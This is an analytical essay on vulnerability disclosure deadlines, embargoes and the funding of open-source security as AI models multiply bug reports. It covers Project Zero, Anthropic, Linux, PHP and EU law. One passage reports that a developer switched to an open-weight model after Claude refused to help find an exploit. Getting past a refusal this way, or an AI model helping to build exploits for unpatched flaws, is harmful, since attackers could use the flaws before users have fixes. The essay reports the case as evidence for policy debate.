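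Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a simpler rule on 13 November. Project Zero will publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set out a different schedule. The details below also draw on the policy itself, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*:

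| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in late 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
| Extensions | Rare exceptions | 14 days on request if the fix is progressing, more in exceptional cases |
| Wait between a patch and full details | No separate period | 30 days, down from 45 |
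| Flaws already under attack | Google's separate policy | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It also promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many findings.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold a vulnerability's details once a patch exists. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days because AI lets attackers work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. A vendor that works quickly still gives its users more time, since a fix on day 10 of a 60-day period leaves them 50 days to install it. Anthropic still thinks it is worth withholding the full details for a month.

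Project Zero and Anthropic also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero has one deadline for everything it reports. The argument is right about likelihood, but expected harm depends on both likelihood and severity. A team that can't fix everything in 30 days should start with the worst flaws, and Anthropic's two deadlines encourage this a little. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, which matters because Claude's ratings tend to be too high.

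Project Zero also simplified its rule to reduce its workload. It now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it had been negotiating with vendors over whether each one was fixed. Publishing on a set date removes most of that work. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they won't affect when it publishes.

Anthropic's new deadlines may cover only a minority of its reports. They don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. By early November, nearly two thirds of Anthropic's reports had gone out without a security firm's review. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to the unreviewed findings.

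### When several people find the same flaw

The Linux kernel's maintainers have gone further than either organisation. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to identify a bug to treat it as public. According to Slashdot, Willy Tarreau, the kernel developer who wrote the guidance, says this is because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. Reporters should still keep the reproducer private and send it only if a maintainer asks, so that attackers don't get a ready-made way to trigger the bug.

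Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had suggested such a rule on 6 May 2026, in a message that *Documentation* (Peisach, 2026) quotes. He considers AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". He also objected to the extra work, according to Tom's Hardware (*Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). Reporters can't see what others have sent to a private list, so maintainers were sorting through duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier. Even if no attacker found the same bugs, handling them in public would save the maintainers time.

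Other open-source developers debated the question that spring on oss-security, a public mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) pointed to a flaw that several groups using AI reported while the first report was still under embargo. He concluded that projects should refuse embargoes for AI-found flaws if secrecy slows the fix, because they cannot know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet.

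Stanley (2026) summarised the replies to a similar question he asked in April. One reply was that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could easily repeat an AI finding is like saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any vulnerability. This is a good objection to Torvalds's "by definition", because someone else is much more likely to repeat a quick search with a cheap model than a long and costly one with a restricted model. A project could ask how the reporter found the flaw before deciding how long to keep it secret, though the answer will become less reassuring as costs fall.

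Stanley still advises his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary. He also tells them to be careful about using public AI services to write fixes or advisories for secret flaws, because that shares the flaws with another company.

So far, the evidence that researchers find the same flaws as each other is stronger than the evidence that attackers find them too. If attackers often found these flaws, they should be exploiting a larger share before disclosure. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities showed no such rise by mid-July 2026.

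### When a fix or a rumour gives the flaw away

An open-source project can also reveal a flaw while repairing it. In the spring of 2026, Hyunwoo Kim reported a vulnerability called Dirty Frag to the Linux kernel's security team. *Vulnerability embargos are dead* (Jericho, 2026) recounts that Kim then found information about the flaw was already public, declared the embargo broken, and released the technical details with a working exploit. Another researcher later explained that he, and others before him, had noticed the fix in the public code.

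People have always been able to study public fixes in this way, but AI agents can do it for every change in many projects. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, believes he has seen this happen. His website began to receive requests that tested for the same kind of flaw about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. He had expected attackers to need a few days, and would have considered a release within a week or two fast enough, according to Willison (2026).

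Madhavapeddy then tried it himself. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that his AI agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. He could therefore have used it well before the patch was public. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This is one developer's experience, and a probe is not a successful attack. But the experiment with his own agents is harder to dismiss. It weakens a common argument for partial secrecy, that people can safely know a flaw exists as long as they don't know the details. Project Zero's early notices give only the product and the dates, much less than Madhavapeddy gave his agents, but an attacker can still learn from them which product is worth searching.

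If public clues are so useful to attackers, projects need to release fixes sooner after writing them. Even curl's 48 hours between publishing a serious fix and releasing it is long if attackers need ten minutes. But curl needs that time for testing, and skipping the tests could break programs that depend on it.

### PHP's 71 days

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 one of its developers noticed that a request could leave damaged data behind if it ran out of memory at exactly the wrong moment. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes what followed. Nobody had found a practical way to attack a server with the flaw, and each proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as forcing changes to many extensions written by other people. The security team made decisions by consensus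 and could not agree on a fix. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a structural failure.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. The security company Wiz reported it on 24 August, five days after finding it with help from Google and OpenAI models, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) quotes.

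Three parties had reported the flaw within two weeks, but we can't infer from this how often separate teams find the same flaw in ordinary software. PHP is an obvious target, and Calif was auditing it as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet, although the foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent. Still, an embargo on a flaw like this is risky, because if three friendly teams can find it in two weeks, an attacker might too.

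The fix was the top priority for the foundation's security staff from 11 August, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The project released it on 21 October, 71 days after the first reports. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September. Anthropic's 14-day extension would have moved it to 24 September, still almost four weeks before the fix. Anthropic can allow more time for exceptionally complex repairs, and PHP would probably have qualified. Project Zero also makes rare exceptions, as it did for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws.

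The embargo held until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the CVE numbers for the flaw and a second, related one fixed in the same release began to circulate online, without technical details. The project announced that a fix was coming and brought the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after it deleted the original.

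Early the next morning Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance to prepare its own products and was supposed to keep the flaws secret, published software containing the fix. This revealed more about the flaws than the original leak had, and attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to questions about the release, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

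Someone may have known about the flaw even earlier. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP on 17 October, three days before the leak. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) adds that Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on real systems. It is also unclear whether the attacker found the flaw independently or heard about it from someone.

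*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after the release, but most of it seems to have failed. CrowdSec, a company that blocks attacks on websites, counted 1,187 internet addresses that tried to exploit the flaws in the first five days (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). It saw no mass exploitation, because no public exploit yet worked reliably on a standard PHP installation.

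That is a point in favour of Anthropic's 30-day wait after a patch. The fix was public and thousands of people had a reason to study it, yet no reliable exploit became public within five days. Publishing the full details on the first day would have saved attackers some of the work of building one. Withholding the details may not have stopped the most capable attackers, who don't publish their exploits.

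Users needed the time, because on release day many people who run servers were still working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the fix. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, Greig reports. Changing the length of the embargo would make little difference to those systems, because they remain vulnerable when it ends.

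Another PHP flaw, which also allowed attackers to run code on a server, became public two days after the October release, before there was a patch. According to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026), the project was still preparing the update on 19 November. Publicity is the strongest pressure that a disclosure deadline can apply, but four weeks of it had not led to a released fix.

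### "A deadline adds no hands"

Maintainers were already objecting to outsiders' disclosure deadlines before AI models became this good at finding flaws. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent reported a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing tool maintained largely by volunteers and included in many commercial products. The flaw was in code for a video format from 1990s computer games. FFmpeg's developers fixed it but complained publicly that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code and setting a deadline, when it could have sent patches or money.

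The same year, Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, stopped accepting embargoes. Many large companies use this library to read XML, a common data format. Vulnerability reports were taking him several hours a week, and he decided to treat them like any other bug, making them public immediately and fixing them when he had time.

FFmpeg's developers wanted more help before publication, and Wellnhofer wanted no secrecy at all, but both objected to a well-funded company deciding when an unpaid person has to work. Wellnhofer's approach removes the maintainer's deadline but leaves users bearing more of the risk.

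Shorter deadlines make this arrangement harder for maintainers. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 vulnerability reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month in the summer of 2026. About three quarters contained something that needed attention.

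Some of the delay is also outside the maintainer's control. According to Willison, GitHub used to assign a CVE number to an rclone flaw in two or three days, but by August it took three to four weeks. Waiting for the number before releasing a fix would use up most of a 30-day deadline, so Craig-Wood releases fixes without a CVE number.

### What the finders reply

Project Zero's main reply is that attackers don't wait until maintainers have time to fix a flaw. They can search a project with one volunteer as easily as one with a hundred engineers, and a longer embargo doesn't stop them from finding the same flaw. Silvanovich therefore wants vendors to prepare ways to protect users before a patch exists, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable part of a program.

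Some people would abolish the waiting period for serious flaws. A security expert quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90 day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* urges developers to fix every critical flaw immediately and assume that attackers are already using it. This is sensible when the fix is simple, but PHP's developers needed ten weeks to finish their fix, even though they worked on it full-time.

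Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. To help, it includes guidance with each report and a suggested patch where possible, scans critical projects for free, and gives eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription. This could save a lot of time on simple flaws. It would have helped less with PHP, where people had already proposed several fixes and the difficulty was choosing one that wouldn't break other software.

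The promise to agree on a pace addresses the maintainers' objection more directly, but it partly defeats the purpose of a short deadline. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reports a flaw, not when its model finds it. If a project can handle five reports a month and Anthropic has found 50 flaws, the last few will wait most of a year before their deadline starts. During that time another model could find them, and the maintainer wouldn't know they existed. Reporting all 50 at once would let the maintainer choose the most urgent, but it would start all 50 deadlines together, and the project could not meet most of them.

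### Reactions to the shorter deadlines

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws before it changed its policy. They worried most that if the change were immediate, Project Zero would publish flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also warned that a strict deadline could make them fix Project Zero's findings ahead of more serious flaws reported by others, and that vendors which could not meet it might stop trying. Project Zero responded by spreading the reduction over more than a year.

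That schedule addresses the first concern better than the second. A vendor with a fixed number of engineers will still be tempted to handle reports with deadlines first, though a Project Zero report may be less urgent than one from a researcher who sets no deadline. If every finder set the same deadline, the vendor would no longer have this incentive, but it would have even more work due within 30 days.

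For now, the two announcements bind only the two organisations that made them, although *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* (Shepherd, 2026) presents them as a new deadline for software vendors and maintainers in general. Other finders can keep the 90-day norm, publish immediately or let the vendor decide.

Anthropic has not consistently enforced its existing deadline either. It still holds reports of high and critical flaws that remain unpublished after 90 days. In November it began giving maintainers of the affected software another 30 days, after which it says it will publish the reports on its dashboard. Zorz points out that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long. If Anthropic publishes the reports on schedule, attackers will get details of serious flaws that may have no fix. If it extends the time again, maintainers will have less reason to take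 the 30-day deadline seriously.

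## Who pays to secure code that everyone uses?

The people who write open-source code do much of the work of securing it, often without pay. In a 2024 survey of 437 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that channels money to them, 60% earned nothing for their work, according to Gooding's *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source* (2024). In 2026, companies committed billions of dollars to finding and fixing flaws, but mostly as access to AI models or services for their own customers, and only a small part was money that could pay maintainers.

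### Why each company waits for the others

Suppose 100 companies use the same free library. Keeping it secure costs $100,000 a year and spares each company $5,000 a year in expected losses from attacks. Together they save $500,000 a year, five times the cost. But a company that paid for it alone would spend $100,000 to save $5,000.

If 100 companies split the cost of securing a project they all use, each pays $1,000 and saves $5,000. But any one of them can do better by keeping its $1,000. The project then loses 1% of its budget, and if its security gets 1% worse, the company loses about $50, leaving it $950 better off. The other 99 can make the same calculation, but if all 100 stop paying, each keeps $1,000 and loses $5,000.

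Economists call this free riding. If $n$ companies each gain $b$ from upkeep that costs $c$, the upkeep is worth paying for when

$$n\,b > c$$

but a company will pay for it alone only when $b > c$. A very large user may meet the second condition. If one bank in the example stood to lose $150,000 a year, it would gain by paying for everything, and the rest could use the library for nothing. That helps to explain why the same few technology companies and banks keep appearing among the donors.

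AI has increased the work of securing open-source code. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine that messages to its security inbox rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Node.js used to get six or seven vulnerability reports a month and got more than 30 in the month to 15 January 2026, according to the OpenJS Foundation. Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers, according to a study covered in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026).

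### Who ought to pay?

**Companies that sell products built on the code** are the obvious candidates to pay. They profit from it, can hire engineers, and can pass the cost on to customers, so that people who use more of the code pay more. They also save a great deal by using it. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Quintin (2026) argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that corporations should contribute both money and people.

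But this gives no seller a reason to pay first. Even a seller that wants to pay may not know whom to pay, because one product can depend on hundreds of components and most open-source applications don't come with a machine-readable list of their components. Also, some of the heaviest users, such as hospitals and ministries, don't sell software.

**Model developers** have a more specific obligation to pay. Their products make attacks easier, and they send maintainers thousands of vulnerability reports from their own searches. Most people think a factory that pollutes a river should pay for the cleanup, even if someone downstream could do it.

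Model developers can answer that they did not write the flaws, that attackers may use another company's open-weight model, and that reporting a flaw lets somebody fix it before an attack. Charging them for every report might also discourage them from reporting. These are good arguments against making developers pay for open-source security in general, but weaker ones against making them pay for the work their own reports cause.

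A rough calculation suggests that paying people to handle the reports they receive is affordable. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations in April 2026 and had sent 5,087 reports by early November, or about $790 a report. Contrast Security's example of an AI scan priced an engineer's time at about $72 an hour, so $790 would pay for about 11 hours. Stenberg says a report takes hours to days. The gift would have covered a good part of the work if it had gone to the people who received the reports, but it went to organisations that decide what to fund.

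**Governments** can make free riders contribute through their taxes, which appeals to fairness cannot do. Secure open-source code is what economists call a public good, because one more user takes nothing away from the others and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. States fund flood defences for the same reason. But unlike a flood defence, which protects the country that built it, a German audit of PHP protects websites everywhere, so governments can free-ride on each other just as companies do. Taxpayers would also be subsidising some of the world's richest companies.

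**Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply** should pay, according to one argument from the economics of law. It aims to minimize the total cost, regardless of who profits or who is to blame. If a flaw takes 20 hours to fix at the source, and 1,000 companies would each need five hours to repair their own copies, fixing it at the source saves 4,980 hours. By the same reasoning, the finder should write the reproducer because they already understand the flaw, and users should install the fix because nobody else can.

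Applied alone, though, this rule would leave volunteers with much of the cost, because they can often make the repair most cheaply. It is more useful for deciding who should do the work than who should pay for it.

### A volunteer is not a supplier

Many maintainers object to being part of this calculation. Unlike a supplier, who is paid under a contract and can charge extra for urgent work, a volunteer has published code that others may use at their own risk. The OpenJS Foundation writes that its projects are not commercial support teams and that maintainers are not "on-call for the world's automated scanners". On this view, a company that wants an urgent fix can write it, pay somebody to write it, or wait.

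The main objection to the view that volunteer maintainers owe users nothing is that the people harmed often can't fix the code themselves. A patient can't patch a vulnerable software library that their hospital runs. Some code also no longer has a maintainer, so if volunteers owe nothing, nobody is responsible for it. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, estimates that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are still in use after being abandoned or retired.

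But imposing a duty on volunteers would not get the code fixed either, because they can quit. The maintainers seem right about who may demand what from whom, but their view does not settle who should protect the patient.

### Where the money went in 2026

Most of the new money went through two Linux Foundation bodies, OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a fund that pays for audits and security staff. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for them from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Zemlin, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it gave $2.5 million to the two bodies and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many volunteer projects.

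These two announcements may include some of the same money. The seven donors belong to five corporate groups, and Amazon's share was $2.5 million. If the other four groups each gave the same amount, Anthropic's share in March was also $2.5 million, which matches the sum it announced in April. The total is therefore between $14 million and $16.5 million.

Other commitments differed widely in size and kind:

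| Source | Sum | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and Red Hat, May 2026 | $5 billion | Investment in Lightwell, a repair service mainly for business customers |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support for defenders of all kinds |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $100 million | Model credits for Glasswing |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, four sessions since late 2024 | About $1.9 million | $10,000 per project, with training |
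| Sentry, October 2026 | $1 million | One year's gifts to maintainers and foundations |

Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, gave open-source maintainers a million dollars, up from $750,000 the year before, according to Miricioiu's *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (2026). Sentry is much smaller than most of the other companies, so the voluntary model can work, at least for a company that wants it to.

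A gift of the same size also matters more to a smaller foundation. According to figures Zorz cites, the Linux Foundation had revenue of $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation had $2.4 million, so Anthropic's $1.5 million was worth more than seven months of Apache's revenue.

*Open Source is one person* repeats a Harvard estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion. The $16.5 million is less than $2 for every million dollars of that value. This comparison is not very informative, because what users would lose without the code has little to do with what it costs to maintain.

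Wages are a better measure. A full-time engineer paid $72 an hour costs about $144,000 a year, so one engineer for each of the 680 projects that Anthropic has sent reports to would cost about $98 million a year. That is six times the cash grants of spring 2026, but about the same as the credits Anthropic set aside for Glasswing.

### What money bought for PHP

PHP has had several kinds of help, and October's emergency tested them. The project has only one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*.

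*Der Staat fährt schwarz. Oktober 2026 im E-Government-Rückblick* (Knebel, 2026) reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a federal body that funds open-source software, first helped PHP by paying for an outside audit of its core, the first in more than ten years. Follow-up work in 2024 found early signs of one of the two flaws that PHP fixed in October 2026. The money therefore led to the discovery of the problem two years before anyone else reported it, but not to a repair.

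Help with repairs came later, in the form of labour. The PHP Foundation used a grant from Alpha-Omega to set up its Ecosystem Security Team in spring 2026. In September the team added Daniel Scherzer for a short period to handle reports that improve PHP but do not count as vulnerabilities (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). Most of the findings curl received from Anthropic's scanner were of this kind, and someone has to handle them because bounty hunters have no reason to.

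OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) says funded engineers made the intensive final work possible, and concludes that funders should pay for testing, decision-making and maintenance as well as audits. OpenSSF distributes such funding, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the two-year gap between audit and fix supports it. The PHP Foundation blames weak decision-making as well as limited resources, so more money alone might not have closed the gap.

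German authorities also saw the effects of a failure on 21 October, when federal, state and local offices took websites offline as a precaution, including the state of Hesse's main site and police pages for reporting crimes. Knebel, who advises public bodies on technology, calls the state a free rider. Germany is spending €108 million over four years to move federal websites to a system built on PHP, according to *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (Bergmann, 2026). The PHP Foundation received $730,534 from all its contributors in 2025.

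Bergmann declines to argue from those two numbers that PHP deserves more funding, and most of the €108 million pays for moving the sites. But Knebel points to a practical remedy, buying maintenance through public contracts. Reserving 1% of the German contract for PHP's upkeep would have provided €270,000 a year, more than a third of the foundation's 2025 income.

### Credits, cash and labour

Donors tend to give more in credits for their own products than in cash. Anthropic's credits for Glasswing were worth up to 25 times its cash gifts. Projects in the fourth session of GitHub's fund got $10,000 in cash and $100,000 in credits for Azure, the cloud service run by GitHub's owner, Microsoft, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. Credits cost the donor less than their list price, and maintainers can't use them to replace the pay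 they lose when they take time off from another job.

Zemlin, who welcomed the credits, writes that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, was at first sceptical of AI-written patches but now finds some of them "pretty good". Credits are useful to a project that can act on what the model finds, but they mostly add to the backlog of a project that already has a long queue of reports.

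Cash is more flexible, but $10,000 buys only about three and a half weeks of an engineer's time. GitHub's fund pays that amount over a year, with $6,000 during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two later security checks, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era*. One participant, evcc, which makes software for charging electric cars, wrote that the real value was hearing experts explain the subject.

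The fund publishes more results than most. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that the first 138 projects issued 191 new CVE records and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) reports that, in the first two sessions, projects also fixed over 1,100 problems found by CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner. These figures count work done, but without a comparison to similar unfunded projects, nobody can tell how much of it would have happened anyway. Projects could have used CodeQL without the fund, since it is free for public projects.

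Alpha-Omega's results are even harder to interpret. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on 14 projects, which led to more than 60 audits and 52 fixed vulnerabilities, according to SoftwareSeni's *Why the open source maintainer crisis became a boardroom emergency*. That is about $112,000 per fixed vulnerability, a hundred times what curl's bounty paid per vulnerability reported. But the bounty paid only for reports, while Alpha-Omega's grants also pay for salaries and for preventive work that isn't counted as a fixed vulnerability.

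Research on the general question has barely begun. Messieh's *O$$ security* (2024), a self-described proof of concept, looks for a correlation between projects' funding and their security practices. A correlation would not show that funding improves those practices, because popular projects may attract both donors and careful maintainers.

| Form of help | What it provides | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
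| Model credits | Searches and draft fixes | Many more findings, most of them still without a patch |
| Cash | Time, training, audits | Counts of work done, with no comparison group |
| Salaried security staff | Triage, repairs, releases | Favourable accounts from PHP and OpenJS, without figures |
| Patches sent with reports | Part of the repair | Maintainers fixed 56% of the flaws in Microsoft's MDASH pilot |
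| Shared triage teams | Checking, removing duplicates | No measured effect on fixes |

The OpenJS Foundation calls the effect of paid security roles "immediate and measurable" but gives no measurements. Even so, salaried staff are probably the most useful help for an overloaded project, because they can take over any of its tasks and stay long enough to earn trust. However, the grants that fund them eventually end. When the $12.5 million was announced, Kroah-Hartman said that grants alone would not solve the problem and that maintainers needed help with triage.

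### Coalitions that share the repair work

Companies founded at least five alliances between May and July 2026 to share such work. Infosecurity Magazine compares them:

| Coalition | Led by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Repairs the exact versions its customers use |
| Athena | Chainguard | Pools members' findings and gives members patched versions before disclosure |
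| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Checks reports and sends fixes to the original projects |
| OSERA | FINOS, a finance industry group | Pays once for fixes to old versions that several banks use |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | Develops shared tools for protecting AI agents |

Lightwell and Athena avoid free riding by giving members something that outsiders get later or not at all. A bank will pay for early protection even if appeals to fairness don't persuade it. But everyone else has to wait, and in the meantime more people know about flaws that aren't yet public. Chainguard, which runs Athena, exposed PHP's fix in October by publishing patched software too soon.

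Akrites returns its fixes to the original projects, so anyone can benefit without joining. Each member lends one to ten engineers and pays a fee, and Alpha-Omega provides the first funding. In return, the shared team ranks incoming reports by lists that members draw up, so the flaws that worry a large bank may get attention before those that worry a small clinic.

Akrites also promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer (Linux Foundation, 2026). Some open-source developers had heard that it would take over any project that fixed flaws too slowly. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that the promise covers only those unmaintained packages.

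These projects have begun work but have produced few results. OSERA's pilot adapted fixes to old versions of four Java frameworks and delivered them to three banks. Chainguard says Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July, without saying how many it had fixed. Akrites received thousands of reports in its first two months, and Robinson, who is also its chief technology officer, estimates that 30% were duplicates. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that promoting such a project is much easier than running disclosure on a large scale, and that public records will show whether it works.

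Akrites requires a patch with every report, and Robinson expects the system to produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day. Maintainers have been fixing about three of Anthropic's reports a day. Most of the patches will have to wait for review unless the lent engineers also help review them inside the projects, which they can do only where maintainers trust them.

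## What do laws require of each group, and what do governments supply?

EU law puts most duties on companies that sell software and largely spares volunteers. The United States leaves most of the same work voluntary, but it pays for the vulnerability records used worldwide. The public services that maintain those records were struggling before AI systems multiplied the number of reported flaws.

### What the EU requires of software companies

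The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It calls a company that markets such a product under its own name a manufacturer, even if the product is free. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the main duties start on two dates:

| Date | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
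| 11 December 2027 | Ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, fix flaws for at least five years in most cases, and report flaws in components to the people who maintain them |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The reports go through a website to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The website was running by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

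This duty applies to few vulnerabilities, because it requires reliable evidence of an attack, and attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws.

But the reports are sensitive. Mosk cites a finding that a flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days after someone detects an attack, so in about half of such cases European authorities could know about a working attack for more than a week before users have a fix. The Act restricts who may see details of unfixed flaws and lets national teams delay sharing them in exceptional cases. However, its reporting articles do not expressly forbid governments from using the information for their own spying.

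The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. It continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, but manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems.

The ban on shipping products with known exploitable vulnerabilities may be harder to meet. A company with hundreds of unchecked AI findings will have to work out which ones an attacker could use in practice. Most may be ordinary bugs, as they were at curl, and those would not block a release. The rule gives companies a reason to look less closely just before a release, although the Act also requires regular testing.

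A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer and address the flaw in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share that too, which makes it harder for companies to rely on volunteer maintainers while keeping their own fixes private.

The duty to report flaws could also bring maintainers more reports. If 200 companies scan the same library and find the same flaw, each must report it, and none has to check first whether someone else already has. They also don't have to pay the maintainer or help with the review.

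Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Which open-source projects does the Act cover?

The Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also creates a third category between volunteers and manufacturers, called the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable.

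Suppose Ana writes a free library for reading images. Her position depends on what she and others do with it:

| Situation | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ana publishes the library free and takes donations that only cover her costs | Outside the Act |
| Ben sends Ana a fix | Ben is outside the Act, because he isn't responsible for the library |
| A non-profit foundation supports the library for years, and companies use it in their products | The foundation is a steward |
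| Ana sets up a company that sells support for the library at a profit | Her company is probably a manufacturer |
| A camera maker builds the free library into its cameras | The camera maker is responsible for the whole camera, including its copy of the library |

Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent they take part in development. They cannot be fined. An individual maintainer cannot be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons.

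Stewards' reporting duty starts on 11 December 2027, when Article 24 of the Act begins to apply. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the duty alongside the September 2026 date for manufacturers, so readers could easily mistake that date for the stewards' start date. On its page *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, ENISA writes that stewards will use the website "once applicable".

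When attackers targeted flaws in PHP in October 2026, the PHP Foundation had no duty under the Act to report the attacks, even if it counts as a steward. A company selling a product that contained PHP did have that duty if it knew that attackers had exploited one of the flaws in its product.

### Who pays when a flaw causes harm?

The Cyber Resilience Act works mainly through fines. Victims can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, though courts can presume either when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain.

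A company can be liable for failing to provide security updates, even if a criminal carried out the attack. But a court can reduce the compensation if the victim carelessly failed to install a fix.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. Only individuals can claim, not companies. If attackers used a flaw to disable a medical device, a patient injured as a result could have a claim against the manufacturer. A company that lost a week's production to the same kind of flaw would have to rely on its contract or other laws.

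Non-commercial open source is exempt here too. If Ana's free library makes the camera unsafe, the camera maker is liable and Ana is not.

In the United States, software licences usually disclaim liability for almost everything, and courts often enforce those terms. The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress passed no such law. Secure design is mostly voluntary. Since 2024, companies have been able to sign a legally non-binding "secure by design" pledge run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Rules are stricter for some products. For instance, makers of connected medical devices must give regulators a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components.

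### Should vendors be strictly liable?

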